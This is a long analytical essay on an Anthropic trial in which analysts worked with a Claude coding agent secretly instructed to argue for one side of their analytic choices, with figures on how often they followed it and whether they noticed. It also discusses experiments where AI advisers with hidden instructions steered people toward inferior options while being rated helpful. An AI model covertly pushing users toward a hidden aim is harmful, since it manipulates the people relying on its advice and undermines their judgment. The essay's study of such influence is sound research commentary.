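In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, so in many of these decisions the analyst probably saw no argument for it.

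Producing such figures requires coding the conversations, which means sorting them into categories by a fixed rule. The order of messages is easy to code, but it is harder to decide whether an analyst who replies "OK, go ahead" to a recommendation has taken a position. If that reply counts as a position, the 39% covers only analysts who let the recommendation pass without comment; otherwise it also includes people who openly agreed. KIberblick gives the figures but not the rule, nor whether people or a language model applied it.

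An analyst's silence is also weak evidence of whether they thought about the agent's argument. An analyst who read it, considered both measures and agreed might type nothing about it, leaving the same log as someone who never read it.

Even so, silence probably accounts for only part of the 86%. If the analysts followed the agent in every silent decision, they would still have followed it in 77% of the others, where they took a position or asked a question. Silence could explain nearly the whole effect only if most of the silent analysts would otherwise have chosen differently.

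### The first proposal

KIberblick attributes the result to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number or proposal comes up first. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. In their best-known demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 percent after a 10 and 45 percent after a 65, although the number on the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

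KIberblick argues that something similar happens in meetings, where whoever speaks first sets the starting point and the others adjust the details but rarely look for a different solution. Experience doesn't reliably prevent this, since the real-estate professionals described in The Transmitter anchored on manipulated prices in their own field. The comparison with the farm task is loose, though, because people can adjust an estimate upwards from 10 and stop too early, but there is no halfway point between difference-in-differences and a comparison of levels.

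Most analysts who stated their own preference first still dropped it when the agent disagreed, so anchoring on the first view stated can't be the whole explanation for the agent's influence. It may have contributed, since these analysts had a flip rate of about 54 points, compared with roughly 76 for the rest (inferred from the overall rate of 72). But the gap could also have arisen because people with firmer views spoke up early.

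### Having no view to defend

The researchers point out that many analysts probably had no opinion yet when the agent gave its own, which would help explain why so few resisted. Even an experienced data analyst may never have considered whether a large farm should count for more than a small one.

On other topics, however, researchers' beliefs can affect their results. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes Borjas and Breznau's reanalysis of a project in which many research teams estimated whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The researchers' beliefs about that question were a major reason their estimates differed, and they affected the estimates through eight choices about how to set up the statistical analysis, much like the choices in the Greenfields task.

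Lasser suspects that an agent's influence depends on how well its lean fits a person's existing biases. If so, an agent that argued against a researcher's convictions about immigration would persuade less often than one that argued about farm weights. The trial can't test this, because none of its four decisions involved anything people feel strongly about.

The lack of a prior view also doesn't fully explain why the experts followed the agent. Someone who is indifferent between two options has no reason to resist the agent's choice, but could just as easily pick the other one. Something else must have led them to choose the agent's option.

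### Effort, trust and argument

One possible explanation is that agreeing saved analysts the effort of thinking the alternative through. It didn't save them any coding, since the agent would write the code for either option and overruling it took only a few words. If this explanation is right, we would expect short replies and few questions, which fits the 39%. Turner reads the study in a similar way, and worries about analyses that depend on "judgment calls its author barely considered".

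Hard choices may make this worse. In *Choice under Conflict*, Tversky and Shafir (1992) found that when each option has real advantages, people more often put off the decision, look for further options or take the default. In classical decision theory, how torn a person feels makes no difference, because they take the option they value most. The Greenfields analysts could hardly put off a decision they needed for their report, and the agent's recommendation was the obvious default.

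But this explanation applies only to analysts who felt torn between two measures of productivity. To feel torn, an analyst has to see what is good about both, and the agent usually presented only one. Some analysts may not have noticed there was much of a choice to make.

Trust is another possible explanation. The analysts had watched Claude write working code for their problem, so they could reasonably have given weight to its advice. If trust was the reason they followed it, sceptics should have been harder to sway. IT之家 reports that trust in AI made no reliable difference, though a trial with 50 analysts could easily have missed one.

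Such trust is more reasonable for some decisions than for others. Claude may well be better informed than a bank's data analyst about how agricultural economists measure productivity. But it had no better information than the analyst about what the Greenfields board wanted, and several of the decisions depended on that.

The agent may also have persuaded the analysts with its arguments. It made the strongest case the data would support, and the options were good enough for that case to be strong. Most analysts later repeated at least one of its arguments when they explained their choices. This is consistent with persuasion, but analysts who had gone along without much thought would also have repeated its arguments when they had to give reasons on a questionnaire.

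The analyst who had spent 40 minutes planning replied in one line, which mentioned the agent's recommendation but none of the reasons for it. That suggests the analyst deferred to the agent without being persuaded. But many people who had been persuaded by the reasons would type something equally short, so the reply is weak evidence of why the analyst followed the recommendation.

The logs suggest that anchoring isn't a complete explanation, and they fit well with the idea that many analysts had no firm view. They don't show whether analysts agreed to save effort, out of trust, or because they were persuaded, since each reason would produce the same brief "yes" and all three may have affected the same person. Herdağdelen and colleagues also leave the question open, writing "Whether they were persuaded or went along" before concluding that the agent's priors settled most of the analysis.

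Why the analyst followed the agent affects how much the board can rely on the analyst's approval. An analyst whom the agent persuaded could defend the choice if a board member asked about it, while one who just went along has added no judgment of their own to the agent's advice.

### Was it manipulation?

According to 新智元, Imas called the manipulation "subconscious". That word poorly describes advice that the analysts could read on their screens, though "manipulation" is harder to dismiss.

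The case for the word rests on what the agent left out. It didn't mention the serious drawbacks of yield per hectare because it was instructed to argue for one side. But when a competent adviser recommends something and mentions no serious drawback, people naturally infer that the adviser looked for one and didn't find it. The agent's statements could therefore all be true and still leave the analyst with a false impression of how one-sided the question was.

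Like the agent, a lawyer in court argues only one side, but the judge knows who is paying the lawyer and hears from another lawyer afterwards. The analysts had neither advantage, so they could not discount the agent's advice in the same way. Lasser calls this kind of covert influence "behavioural nudging on a whole new level". Nudging means steering people through how their options are presented, without removing any.

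The argument against using the word is that the agent gave reasons, which is the ordinary, respectable way to change someone's mind. The analysts could check those reasons against the data, ask for the opposing arguments or overrule the agent, and they chose the option it had argued against in 14% of decisions. The reported instructions included no request for flattery or pressure.

In September 2026, Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues published a clearer case of manipulation in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 people rated their options in everyday financial or emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. One adviser was neutral. Another had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, such as a product that locks the buyer into a subscription,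 or avoidance after a fight with a friend. A third had the same hidden aim and a set of established influence tactics.

The two advisers with a hidden aim made a roughly five- to eightfold increase in the odds that people preferred an inferior option. Even so, 87% and 79% of participants in the financial scenarios called these advisers helpful. Most people would readily call this manipulation, because the advisers worked against the people they were advising. The Greenfields agent also had a hidden instruction, but it did not steer the analysts towards an option that was worse for them or for the cooperative.

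On balance, "manipulation" describes the set-up of Anthropic's trial better than it describes the agent's messages. The researchers decided what the analysts would hear and concealed this, as experimenters often must. If a fertiliser company secretly gave an agent the same kind of prompt to get the measure that suited it, the word would be fair, even if all the agent's arguments were sound. It would fit badly if a model with no such prompt recommended yield per hectare because its training left it with that preference. The analyst might hear the same argument, but nobody would be concealing a purpose.

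### How to separate the explanations

Every analyst in the trial had the same kind of agent, which spoke up early and argued for its side. Researchers would have to vary those features at random to find out which mattered, as they did with the agents' leans. Sabour and colleagues' experiment is a useful model because comparing its two advisers with a hidden aim shows how much the influence tactics add.

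One obvious variation of the farm task would require analysts to record a choice before seeing the agent's. Another would have the agent recommend an option without giving reasons. Two further changes would help separate explanations that these variations cannot. The researchers could describe the agent to some analysts as an older, weaker model while keeping its advice the same, or pay some analysts a bonus for a well-reasoned choice.

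The table gives the change in the flip rate that each explanation would predict if it were the only one at work.

| Explanation | Analyst chooses first | Agent gives no reasons | Agent seems less capable | Bonus for good reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Large fall | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Persuasion by argument | Little change | Large fall | Little change | Little change |
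| Trust in the adviser | Little change | Little change | Large fall | Little change |
| Saving effort | Some fall | Little change | Little change | Large fall |

Real results would be harder to interpret. For example, an analyst who has to choose first may become attached to that choice, which would lower the flip rate even if anchoring played no part. To test whether a prior view protects people, the researchers would also need a different task, preferably one on which they had asked the analysts for their opinions weeks earlier.

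Such a trial would need more people, but still a feasible number. Testing every combination of the first two changes would take four versions of the agent. Judging by the precision of the original trial, 50 analysts per version, or 200 in all, would let the researchers measure the effect of each change to within about 12 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large fall in a flip rate of 72 points. It would be harder to find out whether reasons matter more when the agent speaks first, because the margin of error would be about 23 points.

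Some of the analysts could also think aloud while they worked, as the 20 professionals did in the hiring-test experiment by Ma and colleagues. When an analyst silently accepts yield per hectare, the log records only the acceptance. A recording might show whether the analyst agreed with the reasoning ("that makes sense, fertiliser isn't free") or just wanted to move on ("fine, whatever, what's next").

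## What the analysts said about their own decisions

After the task, the analysts justified their decisions in a questionnaire without being able to look back at their conversation with the agent, 新智元 reports. They also rated to what extent the final recommendation was their own and how confident they were in it.

Based on the published percentages, 48 of the 50 analysts seem to have answered. The 15% who mentioned the agent would be 7.5 people out of 50, and the 77% who repeated its arguments would be 38.5. If all the percentages refer to the same group, 48 is the only group size up to 50 that fits them.

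| What the analysts did | Share | People, if 48 answered |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated at least one of the agent's arguments | 77% | 37 |
| Rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's | 52% | 25 |
| Rated it as mostly or entirely their own | 35% | 17 |
| Mentioned the agent in any answer | 15% | 7 |

The last row is more surprising if the analysts gave their reasons after rating whether the recommendation was more theirs or the agent's, because anyone who left the agent out of her reasons would have just been asked about it. Neither 新智元 nor KIberblick gives the order of the questions.

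### Whose recommendation it was

The two Chinese accounts disagree about the 35%. IT之家 reports that 52% of the analysts considered the recommendation more their own and "another 35%" considered it mostly or entirely their own, which would add up to 87%. 新智元 counts the 35% as part of the 52%. 新智元 is almost certainly right, because analysts who considered a recommendation mostly or entirely their own would also consider it more their own than the agent's. The paper's abstract also describes the share as "more than half", which would be a strange way to describe 87%.

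The 35% probably refers to all 48 people who answered, since 17 out of 48 is 35%. 新智元's wording could also mean 35% of the 25 people, but that would be 8.75 people. If the figure does refer to all 48, 17 analysts felt that the recommendation was mostly or entirely theirs, eight felt that it was somewhat more theirs than the agent's, and 23 did not say that it was more theirs.

The 25 had reasonable grounds for their rating, because it was about the final recommendation, where the agent's own lean made much less difference than it did on the analytical decisions. An analyst who compared her estimate with the board's threshold and drew the obvious conclusion could fairly say that she had made the recommendation. She would have to trace the estimate back to the choice of measure and method to see how much of it came from the agent. Some analysts may also have taken the question to be about responsibility.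 They were playing the lead analyst, who is responsible for a recommendation whoever suggested it.

With so few analysts, the 52% figure has a margin of error of about 14 points. They were roughly evenly split, and there would have been no majority if one person had answered differently.

### Recall and confidence

The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. People who guess between two options are right half the time, so the strength of this result depends on the exact rate. But it makes one innocent explanation of the 15% less likely, that the analysts had lost track of their decisions over the hour.

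People can remember a choice without remembering where the idea came from. An analyst could correctly recall that she weighted all farms equally and still be unsure whether she or Claude had suggested it.

The analysts rated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. According to 新智元, 0 meant the recommendation was about as good as a coin flip, and 100 meant the analyst would stake her professional reputation on it. Analysts who followed the agent on all four analytical decisions averaged 71, and those who overruled it at least once averaged 73.

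The two groups are small, so the true difference could be larger than two points. If individual ratings typically varied by about 20 points and each group had around 25 people, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 points. The analysts who always followed the agent might have been noticeably less confident than the other group, or slightly more confident.

They also had no obvious reason to be less confident. Both options on each decision were defensible, so an analyst who took all four of the agent's suggestions ended up with an analysis as sound as anyone else's. Confidence in both groups might have been lower if the analysts had considered that another competent analyst could have made different choices and told the board the opposite. Average confidence above 70 suggests that few of them gave that possibility much weight.

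Managers can't easily tell from analysts' confidence which of them deferred to the agent. Someone who had worked through the alternatives would probably sound about as sure as someone who had accepted every suggestion.

### When a repeated argument counts as the agent's

To find the talking points, the researchers compared the analysts' written answers with the logs of their conversations. As an invented example, suppose the agent told an analyst, "Yield per operating cost shows whether farms get more out of what they spend, instead of just spending more." Asked later why she chose that measure, she might write that it "shows whether farms get more out of what they spend". Her wording would be nearly verbatim, which would be hard to explain without the agent.

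She might instead write that the measure "takes costs into account". That is the agent's argument in its most general form, but it is also the first thing most analysts would say in favour of the measure. If she wrote that the cooperative's members care about their incomes, which the agent had never mentioned, there would be no match. The 77% therefore depends on how loosely the researchers matched arguments. According to the abstract, the repetition was "sometimes" nearly verbatim, so 新智元 exaggerates when it says in a subheading that 77% parroted the AI word for word.

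Some matches must be coincidences, because there are only so many good reasons to prefer yield per hectare. The 77% is also a share of people who repeated *at least one* argument, and each person had several chances to do so. If an analyst who had never spoken to the agent would hit on one of its arguments with probability *p* in each of four answers, and the answers were independent, the share with at least one match would be:

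1 − (1 − *p*)⁴

If *p* is 10%, 34% of analysts would match at least once by coincidence. The share rises to 59% if *p* is 20%, and to 77% if *p* is 31%. So the whole result could arise without any borrowing if about three in ten answers happened to contain one of the agent's points. That is plausible under a loose matching rule, especially if the agent gave several arguments for each option.

The abstract gives a chance benchmark of 50% for the follow rate but none for the 77%. The 11 analysts who worked without the agent could provide a rough one if they answered the same questions. The researchers could count how often those analysts' reasons matched the arguments Claude typically made for the option they chose. This would give only 44 answers, but that is enough to distinguish a 10% rate of coincidental matches from a 40% rate.

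Another check would be to compare each analyst's answers with another analyst's conversation in which the agent had argued for the same option. This would be a poor test for general arguments, because the same model defending the same option would probably make similar points to everyone. It would work better for wording, because an analyst whose phrases matched her own conversation much more closely than other people's must have picked them up there.

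Even with a good comparison, the 77% would add little to the evidence that the agent influenced the choices, because analysts who had just gone along with it also needed reasons to give. The figure is more useful for understanding their explanations. The near-verbatim answers show that at least some analysts had read the agent's arguments closely enough to reproduce them from memory, rather than skipping to the code. A board member who read those answers would see competent reasoning, but no sign that the same analyst might have argued just as competently for the other option.

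### Whether silence means unawareness

The other 85% may still have been aware of the agent's influence, since people who justify a choice normally leave out where they got their reasons. A doctor explaining why she prescribed one drug over another will say that it has fewer side effects. She is unlikely to add that a colleague told her this, even if she remembers the conversation.

In this trial, the analysts had even less reason to mention the agent, because the researchers had given it to them and already knew they had used it for an hour.

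Some analysts may also have left out the AI's influence on purpose. A professional who has just been cast as lead analyst may not want to write "because the AI said so", particularly if she suspects somebody is judging her competence.

The ownership ratings offer some evidence that not mentioning the agent didn't always mean being unaware of its influence. When the researchers asked directly how the recommendation divided between analyst and agent, 48% did not rate it as more their own, presumably calling it an even split or more the agent's. Only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their reasons. Even if all of those were among the 48%, another 33%, or about 16 people, left the agent out of their explanations without seeing the work as mainly theirs.

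This shows that the 15% is far too low an estimate of how many analysts recognised the agent's contribution, but not that they understood how strong its influence was. An analyst may credit the agent with half the recommendation because it wrote all the code, and still think that she chose the measure herself.

The appeal to convention is also limited, because it works best for an analyst who found the agent's argument convincing. She chose yield per operating cost because it accounts for spending, even though she heard that reason from the agent. An analyst who went along because Claude is usually right chose the measure because Claude recommended it. If she then writes that she chose it because it accounts for spending, she misdescribes how she decided, whether or not she realises it. The logs don't show how many analysts were persuaded rather than just going along, so they don't show how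 many explanations were inaccurate.

Herdağdelen and colleagues wanted to test whether the agent's influence "remains visible" in what experts say afterwards. The questionnaire was a good test of this, and it showed that someone reading the explanations would usually have missed the influence. It measured only indirectly whether the experts themselves noticed, though KIberblick's headline says they didn't.

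To measure awareness, the researchers would have had to ask the analysts about it for each decision, ideally after they had given their reasons, so that the questions couldn't influence those reasons. For example, the researchers could have asked who first suggested the chosen option and checked the answers against the logs.

Another question would be, "If the agent had recommended the other option, how likely is it that you would still have chosen this one?" Nobody can check a single analyst's answer, because she experienced only one lean per decision, but the coin flips allow a check of the average. About 14 of the 86 percentage points in the follow rate are chance matches, so about one in six of the decisions that followed the lean would have gone the same way regardless. If the analysts' average answer was 15% to 20%, they knew how much the agent had moved them. An average of 70% would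 mean they badly underestimated its influence, which would be much stronger evidence of unawareness than the 15% figure is.

### Older experiments on explaining one's choices

Psychologists have asked people such direct questions before, and the answers give some reason to expect that the analysts would have done badly. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed many experiments in which something influenced people's behaviour and they then had to explain it. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers asked whether it might have mattered, almost all said no.

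Anthropic's study did not include the second question. If the researchers in the stocking study had asked only the first, another possible explanation for the shoppers' silence would have been that people don't normally give "it was on the right" as a reason for preferring a stocking.

Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an older experiment that resembles the Greenfields task more closely, because the influence came from another person's hint. Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he walked past and casually set one of the cords swinging. Many quickly found the solution, which was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When asked how they had thought of it, they tended to say it had just come to them. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the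 hint.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgments. When people explain a judgment, they pick a cause that seems plausible for that sort of judgment, much as an outsider would, so they are right only when the real cause is plausible. On this view, a data analyst who explains why she chose a productivity measure will list the things that ought to decide the question, such as costs and simplicity, whether or not those things decided it.

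A later experiment shows how easily people can do this. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. In some rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had *not* chosen and asked them to explain their choice. The participants detected no more than about a quarter of these swaps, a failure the researchers called choice blindness. In the rest, they usually explained a choice they hadn't made. One man praised the earrings of a woman he had turned down, though the woman he had actually chosen wore none.

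The analysts in Anthropic's trial mostly remembered their choices correctly, unlike the people in the face experiment. But a fluent, specific explanation is still poor evidence of how someone decided. If people can give good reasons for choosing a face they rejected a few seconds earlier, an analyst can surely give good reasons for a method she accepted without thinking about it.

Professional experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. In the property experiment that The Transmitter describes, most of the professionals denied that the listing price had influenced them. That experiment comes from Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale's *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987). They had estate agents and students tour a real house in Tucson, Arizona, and gave everyone the same thick packet of information, changing only the listing price. The agents had seven to nine years of experience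 on average. Those who saw a price of $65,900 valued one house at about $67,800 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at about $75,200.

The professionals who denied relying on the seller's price may not have been entirely sincere. They were supposed to value the house independently, so saying they had relied on it would have meant admitting to bad work, whereas the students had no reputation to protect. The analysts had a similar reason to keep quiet about Claude's influence.

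A stocking's place on the table has no bearing on its quality, so shoppers who were influenced by it but cited the knit were wrong about the cause of their choice. Anthropic's study differs in an important way because Claude's influence came with arguments, and an argument can be both the cause of a choice and a good reason for it. In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), Ben Newell and David Shanks make a related objection even to the stocking experiment. Shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and kept preferring the latest pair as long as it seemed no worse. In that case, position affected their choice only through their judgments of quality, and they were right to cite quality as their reason.

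An analyst who repeats Claude's argument could be equally accurate about her immediate reason without mentioning the coin flip's earlier role, which she couldn't have known about. The older experiments make it plausible that many analysts underestimated how much the agent had influenced them, but they are weaker evidence that the reasons the analysts gave were false.

### Statements about AI use

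Many journals and employers now ask authors to disclose whether they used AI. Turner, who had already written sceptically about such disclosures, takes the trial as evidence that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

How much an author's statement about AI use leaves out depends on what it has to cover. Authors know whether they used Claude Code, so a statement that they did is reliable if they are honest. All 50 analysts could truthfully have written: "I used an AI agent to write and run the analysis code. I reviewed the results and take full responsibility for them." That statement would be the same whether an analyst overruled the agent twice or took all of its suggestions. It would leave out what the cooperative's board most needed to know, which is who proposed measuring productivity by cost.

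To disclose an agent's influence, authors would have to notice it, remember it and think it worth reporting. Judging by the questionnaire, few would do all of this without a prompt. If the analysts' reasons had been the methods section of a report, about 7 in 48 would have mentioned the agent. Unless those seven were also the ones it had influenced most, readers might discount the work of the more forthcoming analysts and trust the other 41 too much.

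More specific questions would probably help. When the researchers asked, about half of the analysts credited the agent with at least an equal share of the recommendation, three times as many as brought it up themselves. A journal could ask, for each main choice in an analysis, whether an AI suggested it and whether the authors considered an alternative. Some authors would still misremember, as Maier's participants did even under questioning. People also tend to overrate their ability to notice. Of the participants who had missed every swap in Johansson and colleagues' experiment, 84% said they would notice if someone tried such a trick on them.

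None of the analysts suspected that the agent had instructions to favour one side, so even an analyst with perfect memory and complete honesty could not have disclosed it. A disclosure can only include what its writer knows about the tool. The session log is less limited in this way because it records who suggested what as it happens. The researchers themselves needed the logs to discover that the analysts were repeating the agent's arguments.

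## Analysts without the agent, and the agent without instructions

The coin flips show the effect of an agent leaning one way instead of the other, but not how the analysts would have done without an agent or which options Claude prefers when nobody assigns it a lean. Herdağdelen and colleagues made a comparison for each of these questions, neither of which was randomized.

### The analysts who worked alone

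The 11 analysts who worked on the Greenfields task without Claude Code did much worse than the 50 who had it. 新智元 reports that graders who didn't know which analysts had used the agent found errors of method or coding serious enough to invalidate the result in 6 of the 11 analyses done without it (55%), compared with 3 of the 50 done with it (6%). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it.

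The difference in errors is unlikely to be due to chance. If both groups were equally prone to error, a gap this large would occur less than once in a thousand trials. The size of the gap is much less certain, because an error rate of 6 in 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 83%.

The bigger problem is that the 11 chose to work without AI. They were also less experienced on average, and less experienced analysts probably work more slowly and make more mistakes whatever tools they use, so some of the gap would exist even if the agent were useless. People who turn down an agent may differ in other ways too. If they tend to check everything twice, for example, the comparison understates how much the agent helps.

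Experience probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Just under a third of the 50 analysts with the agent, or about 16 people, had worked in analysis for two years or less. Even if those 16 had produced all three flawed analyses, their error rate would be 19%, still far below 55%. But groups of 16 and 11 are small enough that this difference could plausibly be due to chance, and years of work are a crude measure of skill.

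Comparing people who chose a tool with people who didn't can be misleading, as another of the company's trials shows. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes how, in March 2026, its economics team recruited social scientists who hadn't yet adopted coding agents and gave Claude Code to 400 of them, chosen at random. Over the next six months, this group began 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. The team also followed about 250 researchers who had adopted coding agents by choice, and who produced more research than the nonadopters. Productive researchers may simply have adopted the agents sooner, so the second comparison doesn't establish that the agents caused the extra research. Six months is a short time in which to finish a paper, though, and the free access lasted only two. The trial also measured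 output, not mistakes, so it can't show how much of the gap between 55% and 6% is real.

 

Some of the gap is probably real, because coding agents are good at writing code that runs and at catching slips in it. Even a modest share of the gap would be a meaningful benefit to the cooperative. Its board would probably rather have a valid analysis whose productivity measure was chosen by coin flip than an invalid one whose author chose the measure herself.

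The trial doesn't show that experts must either work without AI and blunder or use it and lose their independence, which 新智元 presents as a paradox. The serious errors were in work that has a right answer, such as code, while the agent influenced analysts on questions that don't have one. An agent could write and check the code without recommending a measure, but all 50 analysts had an agent that favored particular options. To find out whether neutrality has drawbacks, researchers would have to randomly assign analysts to work alone, with a neutral agent or with an agent that argues for one option. The time saved also leaves some room for independent thought, since 25 minutes is probably enough to consider the alternatives on four decisions.

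### What the agent chose without an assigned lean

Ordinary agents aren't told to take sides, as the agent in the trial was, so the researchers also ran it without an assigned lean. KIberblick reports that in 91% of these runs it picked the same five options, the fifth being its recommendation to the board.

An agent choosing at random would pick any particular set of five options in about 3% of runs (one in 32). If the runs that broke the pattern usually differed on only one decision, the agent made its usual choice on each decision about 98% of the time.

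This answers part of the objection, because an ordinary agent evidently has preferences too. These come from its training and are much the same for everyone who uses the model for this task, so their influence wouldn't cancel out across a group of analysts who all used the ordinary agent. In the trial, the agents' influence roughly cancelled out across the group because coin flips gave them opposing leans.

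However, the agent in the trial argued for one measure, whereas an ordinary agent might have a default without arguing for it. It might tell the analyst that both measures are reasonable and ask which one the board cares about, even if it would pick yield per hectare when working alone. It would then probably have much less influence than the 72-point flip rate suggests.

An uninstructed agent might also write the code for yield per hectare without mentioning that there was a choice. Analysts can't overrule a decision they don't notice, so a default the agent never mentions could influence them more than an argument it makes openly. Measuring this would take a trial that randomly assigns analysts to work with an uninstructed agent or alone.

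A default also doesn't necessarily change an analyst's decision. Claude may default to difference-in-differences because most analysts do, and an analyst who would have used it anyway loses nothing by accepting it. The default matters most where it differs from what analysts would have chosen. The default may also change with the next version of the model, or with what a user says about the project.

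### How much experts disagree on their own

Researchers can measure how much choices vary without a shared agent by giving many people the same data and the same question. The best-known of these many-analysts studies is *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), by Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues. They asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones.

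The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to nearly three times the odds (2.93). Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, the other factors an analysis takes into account. Neither the analysts' expertise, nor their prior beliefs, nor the ratings they gave each other's work explained much of the variation.

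The disagreement among the 29 estimates shows readers how much the answer depends on the method. Someone who saw only the estimate of 2.93 would be far too confident in it. Still, twenty teams found an effect using different methods, so it is unlikely to result from one particular choice, although a flaw in the shared data could have misled them all.

If all 29 teams had accepted the defaults of one very consistent agent, most of them might have reported nearly the same number. That number could have been 1.3 or 2.9, and readers would have had no way to know that other reasonable choices led to different results.

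### What agreement is worth when everyone uses one agent

The trial's flip rate allows a rough calculation of how much a shared agent could distort a field. Assume that the agent argues for its default as persuasively as the agents in the trial argued for their leans. Then 72% of choices go whichever way the agent leans. If the remaining 28% split as the whole field would have split without it, the result is:

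share choosing the agent's option = 72% + 28% × share who would choose it unaided

| Would choose the agent's option unaided | Choose it when everyone uses the agent |
|---|---|
| 10% | 75% |
| 30% | 80% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 70% | 92% |
| 90% | 97% |

In every row, a reader would see a large majority for the agent's option, but in the first two rows most of the analysts would have preferred the other option without the agent. A reader could work backwards from 80% to 30% only by knowing which way the agent leaned and how strongly it influenced people.

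Statisticians describe this loss of information with an effective sample size, which is the number of independent opinions that would be equally informative. For *n* analysts whose choices have a correlation of *r* with each other, it is:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the field would otherwise be evenly split, the correlation between two users of the agent is 0.72 squared, or about 0.52. To a reader who doesn't know which way the agent leans, a hundred such analysts provide about as much information as two independent ones. Adding another thousand would barely help, because the effective number can't rise above 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9.

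The loss is smaller if only some analysts use the agent. Anthropic found that the share of quantitative social scientists it surveyed who regularly used coding agents rose from 20% in March 2026 to 40% in October. If 40 out of 100 analysts used the same agent and the rest worked independently, the 100 would be equivalent to about 11 independent analysts. In practice, the 40 would use several different agents and would not consult them on every decision, so the equivalent number should be higher.

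According to IT之家, the researchers warn that many teams using one model with the same defaults could produce a "false consensus" and make reviews of AI safety less independent. For example, two teams might check whether a model behaves deceptively and both let the same agent decide which answers count as deceptive. The second team's agreement would add little to the first team's result.

If fifty cooperatives all measured productivity the same way, they could compare their programmes, and many fields adopt standard measures for this reason. But people usually debate a standard before they adopt it, and everyone knows that it exists, so nobody would mistake fifty uses of it for fifty separate judgments that it was the best measure.

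Having fewer errors may also help a board that commissions a single analysis more than a field that relies on comparing many. When analysts work without the agent, one may drop the small farms by accident and another may miscalculate the costs. Such mistakes often differ from person to person, so across many analyses they partly cancel out or show up as disagreement. If the agent leads analysts to share a default, the effect of that default neither cancels out nor shows up as disagreement.

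### Whether AI analysts agree with each other

The calculation assumes that the agent leans the same way for everyone, and experiments from 2026 give mixed evidence on this. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), by Bertran and colleagues, describes agents that tested a fixed hypothesis on a fixed dataset. The agents ran on two versions of Claude and two of Qwen, and were free to choose how to clean the data and which statistical methods to use. According to the summary in *ForkSCOPE* (2026), their estimates and conclusions varied about as much as those of human teams.

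*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models on one analytical task and found that the same model's output could differ even between runs with identical settings. However, those models wrote their code in one attempt, whereas an agent can run its code and revise it.

Much of the apparent conflict between these findings and the 91% could come from how many choices the researchers counted. The Greenfields figure covers five decisions with two options each, while *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* tracks 193 decisions in each analysis. If an agent makes its usual choice 98% of the time, independently on each decision, it will make all five usual choices in about 90% of runs but all 193 in only about 2%. Two analyses by the same agent can therefore differ in many details and still share the few choices that matter most.

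AI models also seem to differ in how they analyze data by default. In the default runs of *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, one agent fitted about 55 statistical models per run on average and the other about 18. The blog post *150 claude agents same data different results* describes an experiment in which two Claude models, Sonnet and Opus, differed in their "empirical styles", meaning the methods each tended to choose from run to run. Bertran and colleagues also found that the choice of AI model shifted the results, even among methodologically sound analyses.

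So a wide spread of results doesn't make the analyses independent, because they may all be variations on one model's habits. Running Claude a hundred times would show how much Claude varies, which could be quite different from how much experts vary. Adding other companies' models would help, though they have probably learned from many of the same textbooks and papers. AI review may help less, since written critiques from two AI reviewers changed almost nothing in the experiment with 150 agents, according to the blog post.

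Users could also make an agent's choices less uniform by telling it what they believe. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers assigned agents opposing prior beliefs and had them analyse data from political science, public health, psychology and biology. The agents tried different kinds of analysis and often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. If ordinary users have a similar effect on their agents, a field would keep its disagreements, but each researcher might get an analysis that supported what she already thought.

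Weaker cues may not do this. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* found that biased instructions made no statistically clear difference to any overall measure, although with about 20 runs per condition, only a large difference could have been detected. And most analysts have no belief to pass on about a question such as how to weight farms. False consensus is therefore most likely on technical choices that few people have strong views about, and readers are also least likely to question those choices.

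## Other experiments on following AI advice

Anthropic's study covered fifty analysts, one task and one model, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about expert judgment. Other researchers have run related experiments with doctors, essay writers and members of the public, and most found that AI advice strongly influenced participants. The effects often look smaller than Anthropic's 72-point flip rate, partly because the researchers measured them differently.

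### Advisers with a hidden aim

Sabour and colleagues' experiment included a neutral adviser, so it shows how much an adviser sways people by taking sides. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, an earlier version of their *PNAS* paper. Each of the 233 participants worked through three hypothetical scenarios, such as buying a fitness tracker on a fixed budget. One of the four options suited the buyer best. The others were a product that didn't exist, one that cost too much, and a cheap one whose subscription would eventually exceed the budget.

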